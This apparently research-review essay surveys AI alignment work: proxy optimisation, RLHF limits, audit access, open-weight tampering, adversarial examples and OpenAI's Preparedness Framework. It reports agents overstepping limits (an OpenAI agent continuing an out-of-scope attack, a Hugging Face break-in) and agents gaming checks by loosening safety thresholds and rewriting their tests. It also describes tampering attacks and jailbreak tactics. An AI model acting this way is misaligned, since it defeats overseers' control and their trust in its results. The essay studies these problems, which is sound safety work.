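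Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on norms from outside the reward function. They don't think designers can program these norms in, because the norms change with the situation. If a robot is carrying boxes of medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody will care whether it breaks a vase on the way, unless the patients believe the vase is sacred.

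Part of this problem has changed since 2018, because language models train on huge amounts of human writing and so have encountered many norms, including the one against breaking other people's vases. But the worker in the example also expects consequences for violating the norm. The OpenAI agent that noted that an attack was outside the scope of its test, and then continued, seems to have known the norm without expecting any consequences for violating it.

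### How far the theorem reaches

The NeurIPS reviewers accepted the mathematics but had doubts about how much it proved. One restated the main theorem as saying that utility can fall without limit unless the machine can go on forever without lowering it, and found this close to a tautology. The reviewer thought the result came mostly from the assumptions that every attribute is always good and that utility is a sum of separate parts. The main theorem doesn't need the second assumption, which belongs to one set of sufficient conditions. Another reviewer objected that the model assumed an AI system able to do almost any task, and no such system existed in 2020. That objection is weaker now that companies run agents that write code, use tools and work for days. Both reviewers raised their scores after the authors replied.

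The philosopher Sven Neth makes a more precise objection in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Neth agrees that proxies tend to fail but thinks the compactness condition is the wrong explanation. It is too weak in one respect, because it guarantees harm only if some omitted attribute can fall low enough, and in the real world there may be a floor, as there was when *y* couldn't drop below 1. It is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can plainly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

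Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state in which it hits the minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they are now. For a university department that counts publications, the omitted attribute might be the significance of the papers. If publishing papers of no significance would make the department worse than it is today, however many it published, then it shouldn't maximise the count. This result is less dramatic than unlimited harm but easier to apply, since people can judge whether the condition holds without measuring utility. Like the original theorem, it covers only the long run and doesn't indicate how soon the harm would start.

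In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe goal would have to contain. They consider fixed goals that score outcomes rather than actions. In one example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and has to minimise outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also edits the simulator meant to test its code, and a clumsy agent could do neither of these things. In their model, the danger comes from competence, and acting at random is fairly safe.

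They prove a lower bound on the number of bits that the stated reward $\hat r$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger}) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(q)\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome. $V^{\dagger}$ is the lowest value that counts as safe, and *q* is roughly the value people would get from an agent that expertly pursued an unrelated goal. The last term measures how far apart those two values are. Any particular future is very hard to bring about, so 1/*p* could be in the millions or billions. Marklund and colleagues estimate that a safe goal for the coding agent might take millions or billions of terabytes.

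That estimate depends heavily on how rare they take safe outcomes to be. With $V^{\dagger}$ = 0.5, *q* = 0.01 and *p* at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the bound would stay enormous, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. People generalise much further, so someone who knows that a collapsed bridge is bad doesn't need to be told separately that a collapsed dam is bad.

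But they also show that, under mild conditions, some proxy will do better than acting at random however few bits the designer supplies, provided that the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. This fits the two-attribute example, where the machine did well until *x* reached 9. It also gives a reason for the penalty that keeps a language model from changing too much during RLHF.

### Testing the theory on language models

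Nobody has shown that the theory describes the language models now in use. It assumes a machine that keeps optimising a fixed goal, but companies usually stop training a model before release, and its weights then stay the same. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model behaves as if it were still pursuing a goal. There is better evidence from training. Neth cites 2023 experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which true performance rose and then fell as they optimised a simplified reward model.

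Researchers could test the theory directly by training copies of a model for increasingly long periods on a reward that leaves out something measurable, such as whether other people can easily read its code. If the theory is right, readability should keep getting worse wherever readable code lowers the model's score. If readability levels off at a decent standard, the model is probably filling the gap with norms from its earlier training, much as the worker with the boxes does. Researchers could then freeze the weights and give each copy more time on harder tasks. A further decline in readability would suggest that the model was still optimising after training had ended.

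Researchers can test the off-switch game separately by varying how often a human supervisor makes mistakes and how much information the model has about what the supervisor wants. A model that fits the theory would ask for permission more often when it had little of this information and less often when the supervisor was unreliable. Neither factor would have much effect on a model that had only learned to finish tasks.

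## The limits of human feedback and the case for inside access in audits

The theory of incomplete goals mostly assumes that designers write a machine's goal by hand. For chatbots, companies estimate much of the goal from people's choices, using RLHF. This avoids some mistakes, because people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have described beforehand, but it introduces others. Stephen Casper, a researcher at CSAIL, has led much of MIT's work on those mistakes and on how outsiders could check the finished models. He is an author of 11 of the 14 papers the Algorithmic Alignment Group lists for 2024 and 2025.

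### Three steps, and what goes wrong in each

In the first two steps of RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and engineers fit a reward model to their choices. If a share *p* of people prefer answer A to answer B, the standard preference formula, rearranged, sets the gap between the two scores:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An 80–20 split gives A a lead of about 1.39. In the third step, the training program adjusts the language model's probabilities, written π, to make this quantity as large as possible:

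$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is the usual penalty for changing the model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this step, and β sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, models often produce nonsense that scores well.

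In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) collected the known faults of each step of RLHF and divided them into tractable problems, which better methods could fix within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which need another technique, either in place of RLHF or alongside it. They admit that the distinction is not sharp.

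| Step | Tractable problems | Fundamental problems |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Careless, biased or malicious evaluators, and evaluators who see only part of what happened | People judge difficult work badly, and a model can mislead them |
| Reward model | It is expensive to check | One score can't capture a person's values, still less a society's, and training exploits its errors |
| Language model | Less varied answers, weakness against deliberate attacks | It can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards, and may gain by seeking power |

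Two experiments that the survey cites illustrate the distinction. In one, evaluators watched flat images of a robotic hand being trained to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked like grasping. A second camera angle would probably have fixed the problem. In the other, people had unlimited time to look for errors in a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical ones. It is much less obvious what would have helped them.

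Even accurate comparisons lose information. Suppose action A is always worth 1 to an evaluator, while action B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it at 0. B's ratings average 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives A the higher score.

### When a model learns to look good

The reward model predicts what people will approve of, which isn't always what is good for them. When the two differ, training favors what people approve of. If evaluators tend to rate confident wrong answers above hesitant correct ones, the reward model will score confidence highly and the language model will become more confident, whether or not it becomes more accurate. Training can encourage flattery in the same way. More careful evaluators would narrow the gap, but some tasks are too hard for any evaluator to judge, which is why Casper and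 colleagues call the problem fundamental. Raising a score while failing at the underlying task is called reward hacking, and the proxy theorem gives a reason to expect it.

In 2023 an obvious response was to remove the human judge. Companies have since done this for much of their training, using other AI models or automatic checks instead. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) surveyed the results in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* and found reward hacking with human judges, AI judges and automatic checks. They attribute this to the way every evaluator reduces what people want to something simpler, which leads it to give very different behaviour the same score. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer can't distinguish a valid proof from an invented argument that reaches the right answer.

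The survey also describes how the hacking has changed. The mildest cases are long or flattering answers, which the 2023 survey already covered. More serious cases include made-up reasoning and exploiting an AI judge's weaknesses. In the most serious cases, an agent interferes with the evaluation itself, for example by rewriting the tests its code has to pass, which doesn't require fooling a human. The 2023 diagnosis therefore seems right but too narrow, because the problem isn't specific to human feedback.

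Wang and colleagues go further and say that a model trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can develop a general habit of gaming its evaluator, which may extend to deception and survive later safety training. The evidence is recent, and it's unclear how often this happens in ordinary training. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the pattern, but it happened during a test rather than in training, so it is at most a sign of habits from earlier training.

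### One score for people who disagree

Another fundamental problem the 2023 survey identifies is that a single reward model has to represent people with different values. In three studies it cites, evaluators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. RLHF normally treats this disagreement as noise, so the reward model favors the majority's preferences.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out where in the process the minority disappears. It survives the second step, because a score gap of 1.39 still encodes an 80–20 split. The loss comes in the third. The model that maximises the third-step quantity gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and putting in the scores turns this into

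$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\; p^{1/\beta}$$

Companies and researchers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the ratio of people's preferences to the 10th power or higher. If the original model had no preference, an 80–20 split, or 4 to 1, becomes about a million to one (4¹⁰) at β = 0.1, and the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty into two parts. One keeps the model close to the original, weighted by β as before, and the other rewards variety, weighted by α. The exponent on *p* then becomes 1/α, so at α = 1 an 80–20 split among people stays 80–20 in the model's answers.

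The researchers tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, with 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model but has the same ideal result as RLHF. Asked for stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept using the same name. The usual way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, but the text soon fills with non-words. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality on all nine pairs of measures. On the hardest problems in a set of school-level mathematics questions, it beat DPO by 10% with 128 attempts at each problem, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. DPO did better on the easy and medium problems, where a model gains little from trying different methods.

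The method can match the split in people's preferences mathematically, but representing their political views is harder. Slocum and colleagues got the best results between standard training and α = 1, because quality fell when they increased variety too much. At α = 0.2, twice the standard value in their experiments, an 80–20 split in preferences still becomes odds of about a thousand to one in the model's answers. An 80–20 split may also mean that a fifth of people firmly hold a minority view, or that everyone is slightly unsure. In the second case, the model has no reason to give the less popular answer a fifth of the time. Raters in their training data disagreed 37% of the time, and other researchers attribute much of that disagreement to chance.

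### Asking a model for its values

To make a model represent more points of view, researchers need to measure which ones it already expresses, and they usually do this by giving it a survey written for people. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether this method works on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers first asked the models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers from people in 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114 between countries. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that, so reversing the options could make a model appear to match a different country.

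Khan and colleagues then told the models to answer as people from particular countries. The distance between the models' answers and real people's was 6.14 times the distance between people from different countries, or 1.94 times with a prompt optimised by software. German answers would usually be a better guide to Nigerian opinion than a model told to answer as a Nigerian. The researchers also checked whether a country's position on one or two cultural dimensions, such as individualism, predicted how it would group with other countries on all six. The predictions were hardly better than chance for the models, but this was also true for the human data, so the failure reflects the method as much as the models.

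Their last experiment re-examined a much-discussed finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. The original researchers had made the model choose between two groups of people. When Khan and colleagues offered four options and no neutral one, they also got a ranking of countries. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. This undermines the claim that the model has a deeply held ranking, but it doesn't show that the model is impartial. Its developer could easily have trained it to pick the neutral option whenever one is offered, and a bias might still affect its decisions about, say, medical aid. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their plans before running such tests, so that they can't choose the format that gives the most striking result.

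### What an auditor can learn from inside

All these measurements of values depend on a model's outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than outputs to judge whether a model is safe. Their co-authors include Hadfield-Menell and Tegmark, who worry about rather different dangers. The paper distinguishes five kinds of access.

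| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | That a failure exists, if some input triggers it |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each token | The same, with a more efficient search |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model, but no copy of its weights | Almost everything that white-box access allows |
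| White-box | Weights, internal activity and permission to retrain | Hidden abilities, and the internal causes of a failure |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Whether a problem came from the data or from a decision |

A black-box auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so finding no problems is weak evidence about the rest. A company that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. A black-box auditor often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, which matters if the filter might fail. Safety training often suppresses a dangerous ability without removing it, and an auditor who can retrain the model can find out whether the ability is still there.

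Casper and colleagues use flattery as an example of what interpretability could add. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers when users mention that they are conservative or liberal. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it doesn't. Showing that the model's internal activity contains no trace of the user's politics would be much stronger evidence. But a capable model's internal activity probably does contain this information, since it helps predict what the user will write next. The auditor would then have to show that the information doesn't affect the answers, which is much harder.

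Developers' main objection is that inside access could leak a model worth billions, exposing trade secrets or giving criminals a tool. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. Auditors could send their analyses to the developer's servers and get back only the results, perhaps after practising on a mock version of the model. They could work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Or the law could bind them to secrecy and forbid conflicts of interest, as it does for financial auditors in the United States.

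The secure room is the most convincing of these answers. Companies already trust their own staff with the weights, even though rivals regularly try to hire those staff. Remote analysis is less ready, because an auditor could sometimes reconstruct the weights from results that look harmless, and nobody has settled which requests a developer may refuse. A company can also withdraw its invitation to an AI auditor, who has no treaty to rely on as nuclear inspectors do.

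*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access, the weaker kind, because black-box tests work on any model, carry less risk of a leak and show what the system does in use. It concludes that auditors should have at least black-box access, and leaves open when stronger access is necessary. This is compatible with Casper's position. The practical dispute is over which systems are dangerous enough to justify the extra trouble of stronger access.

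### Models that anyone can change

Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model, including people who want to misuse it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems in five areas: choosing training data, making models hard to tamper with, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing them after release. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 6 to 12 months, so a danger that appears in a closed model may soon appear in an open-weight one.

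The hardest part is that developers can't control copies of an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off any filter that comes with it.

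Safeguards inside the model have a poor record. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that even safeguards designed to resist tampering were fragile. They released 64 models so that others could study why, and they recommend tampering tests for important models before release.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start seems to work better than adding safeguards later. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added later, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. But they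 could still use such information if someone supplied it in the prompt, so filtering can't be the only defence.

These are small models, and the result may not carry over to large ones. Casper and colleagues note that another team got little benefit from applying a version of the filtering method to gpt-oss. They think filtering suits whole fields of technical knowledge better than general tendencies such as rudeness. It's also unclear what to do about a field like computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

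### What companies publish about their agents

Outsiders have neither the weights nor an auditor's report for most commercial agents, so they must rely on what the developers choose to publish. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) started the first public database of these systems, *The AI Agent Index*. They used public documents and wrote to developers to record each agent's components, its uses and how its developer managed risk. Developers shared plenty of information about what their agents could do but much less about safety.

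The later edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents in more depth, under six headings: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge led it, with Casper as a senior author. On the AI Agent Index website, the team rates chat agents at autonomy levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at level 4 or 5, where they run with little human intervention. Agents for businesses are at level 1 or 2 while someone is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once in use. The team counts 13 of the 30 agents as having frontier levels of autonomy.

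In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the team calls safety disclosure "dangerously lagging". An index of this kind shows how little a customer can check, but it can't show that an agent is unsafe, since a company may run good tests without disclosing them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues also warn in *Further Details* that the entries describe the agents as of December 31, 2025, and that the products change quickly.

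### What auditors get in practice

Casper is also one of many co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a proper auditing profession. It grades audits on four levels by how far people can trust the result. At the first level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge a particular system. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole, including how it uses unreleased models. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company.

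Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, and say the top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally possible. They also want each audit to expire when the system changes enough, and auditors to have income from outside the companies they inspect.

The events of summer 2026 made companies more willing to give outsiders access. In September Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman quickly backed the idea for OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. The promised access is closer to what Casper and colleagues asked for in 2024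 than anything companies had offered before.

The terms governing this access are weaker than the access itself. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm that has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the work. A group of evaluators has objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. The companies also keep considerable control over what the public learns. The White House accord that followed in late September is also voluntary.

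Inside access also depends on employees feeling free to talk, since evaluators working in a company's offices learn little from staff who won't. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak is a co-author of both the 2023 survey and *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI disputes their account and says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

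Better access won't fix weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about a model outside the test's settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

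METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood documented the Hugging Face break-in. The investigation is a good argument for inside access after something has gone wrong, because nobody who could only send prompts to the models could have counted the agents or read their message boards. But the investigators knew there was something to look for, so their work doesn't show whether embedded evaluators would notice a problem before it caused harm.

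To test whether inside access is worth its risks, engineers could train a set of models, give some of them a hidden flaw, and hand the whole set to teams with equal time but different access. If the access is worth the risks, the white-box teams should find more of the flaws without raising more false alarms. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the embedded evaluators should also be tested on real models. Before each release, they and an outside team could each deposit a sealed list of the problems they expect, and a third party could compare both lists with what goes wrong over the following year. If the outside team's list were just as good, companies would have a fair case for not embedding auditors.

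## Adversarial robustness and the move to OpenAI's Preparedness team

Aleksander Madry's lab studied how badly image recognition models can fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker might take a photograph of a dog that a network labels correctly and shift the colours of its pixels by amounts too small to notice, so that the network labels it a plane. Nakkiran (2019) suggests in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that this attack probably makes the picture a little bluer, because planes usually appear against a blue background.

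Such small changes can work because there are so many of them. A colour image 32 pixels square consists of 3,072 numbers. A very simple network might multiply each number by 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. Changing every number by 0.03 in the most damaging direction would then move the total by about 0.92, which could easily be enough to change the label.

### Training against the worst case

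Ordinary training lowers a network's average error on the images engineers have collected. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed lowering the error on the worst version of each image instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

*x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and *θ* is the network's weights. The loss *L* measures the network's error, and *δ* is the attacker's change to the image. The set *S* contains every change the attacker may make. In the experiments, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most a fixed amount *ε*. The attacker picks the change in *S* that makes the loss as large as possible, and the engineers pick weights that keep this worst loss small.

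Earlier defences mostly responded to particular attacks, so a new attack could defeat them. With this formula, engineers first state what the network has to withstand. If the worst loss is small enough, no change in *S* can fool the network, whichever method the attacker uses.

Nobody can try every change in *S*, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack uses the same kind of calculation as training, but it adjusts the pixels and leaves the weights alone:

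$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows which way to change each pixel value to raise the loss. Each step moves every value by *α* in that direction, and Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, *ε* is 8 and *α* is 2. The attack starts the pixel somewhere between 92 and 108. If more brightness raises the loss, the pixel goes up by 2 at each step until it reaches 108, where it stays.

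The training program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image and repeats this with new attacks throughout training, a method called adversarial training. A theorem in optimisation guarantees that these adjustments reduce the worst loss if the loss function is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

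To check whether PGD was missing much more damaging changes, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of ten images, five from each of two datasets. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

The table shows their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The white-box attacker can calculate gradients from the network itself. The other attacker has only a separately trained copy and hopes that an attack on it will also work on the original.

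| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a pixel, as a share of its range | 0.3 | about 0.03 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under the strongest white-box attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Accuracy under the strongest attack from a copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The defence clearly succeeded on the digits, whereas a network with ordinary training fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a simple one-step attack. It did less well on the photographs, where attacks still succeeded more than half the time, and Mądry and colleagues called the result "far from satisfactory". Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about eight percentage points, from the 95.2% that the same kind of network reached with ordinary training. It needed large networks, because small ones trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label.

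These accuracies are upper limits, because PGD may not find the worst permitted change. They also apply only to the chosen *S*. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply when the permitted change was slightly larger than the 0.3 used in training. Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited other researchers to attack the networks. This was sensible, because the evidence for the defence was that known attacks had failed.

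### The patterns that people miss

Ilyas, Santurkar, Madry and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples come from patterns that help a network classify images. At the time, many researchers thought of adversarial examples as faults that better training would remove.

They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. Suppose blueness scores 0.1 on this measure for telling planes from dogs, fur scores 0.8, and an attacker can lower either by 0.2. Fur still helps at 0.6, but blueness falls to −0.1 and now points to the wrong answer. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish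 between the two features, because both reduce the error.

To test whether such fragile features matter in practice, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked entirely mislabelled. They altered each CIFAR-10 photograph slightly until an ordinary network put it in a different class, then gave it that class as its new label. Under one rule, for example, every dog photograph would still look like a dog to a person but be labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

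The new network labelled 43.7% of the photographs correctly, when guessing would get 10%. With new labels chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for normal training. The new network must have learned something about real frogs from the tiny changes to pictures of dogs, because if it had learned only from what people can see, it would have called ordinary dogs frogs.

They also ran the reverse experiment, altering unrelated images until they produced nearly the same internal activity in a robust network as the original photographs did. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way, with no attacks during training, resisted attacks fairly well. The training data therefore accounts for part of the weakness, and no single detail of the network or the training method can explain all of it.

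This also helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since both have probably learned the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs and found that transferred attacks most often fooled those that learned most from the mislabelled set.

Other researchers published replies in the journal Distill. Nakkiran's had the strongest evidence against a broad reading of the title. He designed an attack that fooled its target network 98.6% of the time but carried over to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with his attack, the new network got 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, which suggests that these adversarial examples contain no useful pattern.

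Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A good classifier for this task could withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. But after the network had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels too, a change of 0.01 made it misclassify almost every test image. Stopping training early gave a robust network, so the weakness in this case came from the training.

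Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network trained on unaltered images that are all mislabelled can still learn to classify ordinary images. He saw the MIT experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this supports their explanation. If a mediocre network labels a horse "frog" because the grass is green, a second network can learn from that mistake that green goes with frogs, which is often true.

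Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's examples and said they had never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. They still claim that fixing the bugs won't be enough. That seems right, and the mislabelling experiment supports it well. The evidence is weaker for their claim that networks trained on the mislabelled set rely more on the hidden patterns than on the visible ones. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with PGD, the result depended on how he limited the attacker's changes. With a limit on each pixel, the visible patterns had more influence.

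People can sometimes see the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed which labels a computer would give them. They did well above chance on most of the images.

### From photographs to chatbots

Image recognition still has this weakness. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025), published eight years after the paper on adversarial training, states it in its title. There is still no agreed explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives another possible explanation in its title. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

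For language models, the most useful part of the 2017 work is probably its method of stating what the attacker can do and then testing against the strongest attack available. Casper's tampering tests apply this method to changes in a model's weights instead of its inputs. The limit on the attacker's changes, *S*, is much harder to carry over. A pixel can be made 3% brighter, but a word such as "kettle" can't be changed by 3%. Attackers also don't need to hide their changes from a chatbot's owner. Someone who wants a recipe for poison can pose as a doctor, ask for a short story or paste in a page of gibberish. Without a workable *S*, engineers who train a model to refuse known tricks have little assurance that it will refuse the next one. Mądry and colleagues were trying to solve the same problem in image recognition.

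The loss is also harder to define. A picture of a dog has one correct label, but whether a model should explain how a computer virus works may depend on who is asking.

The lesson of the 2019 paper applies more easily, at least as a warning. A network that scores well may be relying on patterns its designers never intended, because accuracy is a proxy objective that doesn't measure how the network reaches its answers. A reward model that has learned to favour long answers has a similar fault. But neither paper deals with a model that breaks rules when nobody is attacking it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were not responding to an altered input.

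### Madry at OpenAI

Madry led OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the company created in 2023, for about a year at most. The team looked at whether OpenAI's models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act dangerously on their own. In mid-2024, OpenAI moved Madry to a role concerned with AI reasoning, according to Infobae.

When Madry left OpenAI in May 2026, he wanted to work on how AI could change the way businesses understand information and make decisions. By October he had changed his mind about what was urgent, and in the post announcing his return, which La Nación reproduces in part, he wrote that AI progress had since entered "a different regime". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he had asked Madry to come back and work with him on the pace and implications of that progress, and on how they should affect the company's strategy. The role sounds closer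 to advising on how fast OpenAI should go than to testing individual models.

He returned at a difficult time for the company's safety staff. Earlier that month, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major releases, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic in which he called the company's culture broken.

### What the Preparedness Framework measures

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding which of its models are dangerous enough to need special safeguards. OpenAI first published it in December 2023, when Madry led the Preparedness team. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework covers areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI that improves itself. In each area, testers estimate what a model could do with suitable tools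 and access. The ratings therefore measure ability, so two models with the same skills would get the same rating even if one tended to behave more recklessly.

The two levels that matter most are High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, since it could do serious damage before any customer uses it. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, outside experts and tighter security.

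In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, or carry out sophisticated attacks, with little or no human guidance. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) adds that such a model could plan its own attack when given only a broad objective.

OpenAI first warned in early August 2026 that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, encrypted its weights more strongly and paused any work on the model that didn't meet the new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the possible rating and the break-in as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards at every stage of training.

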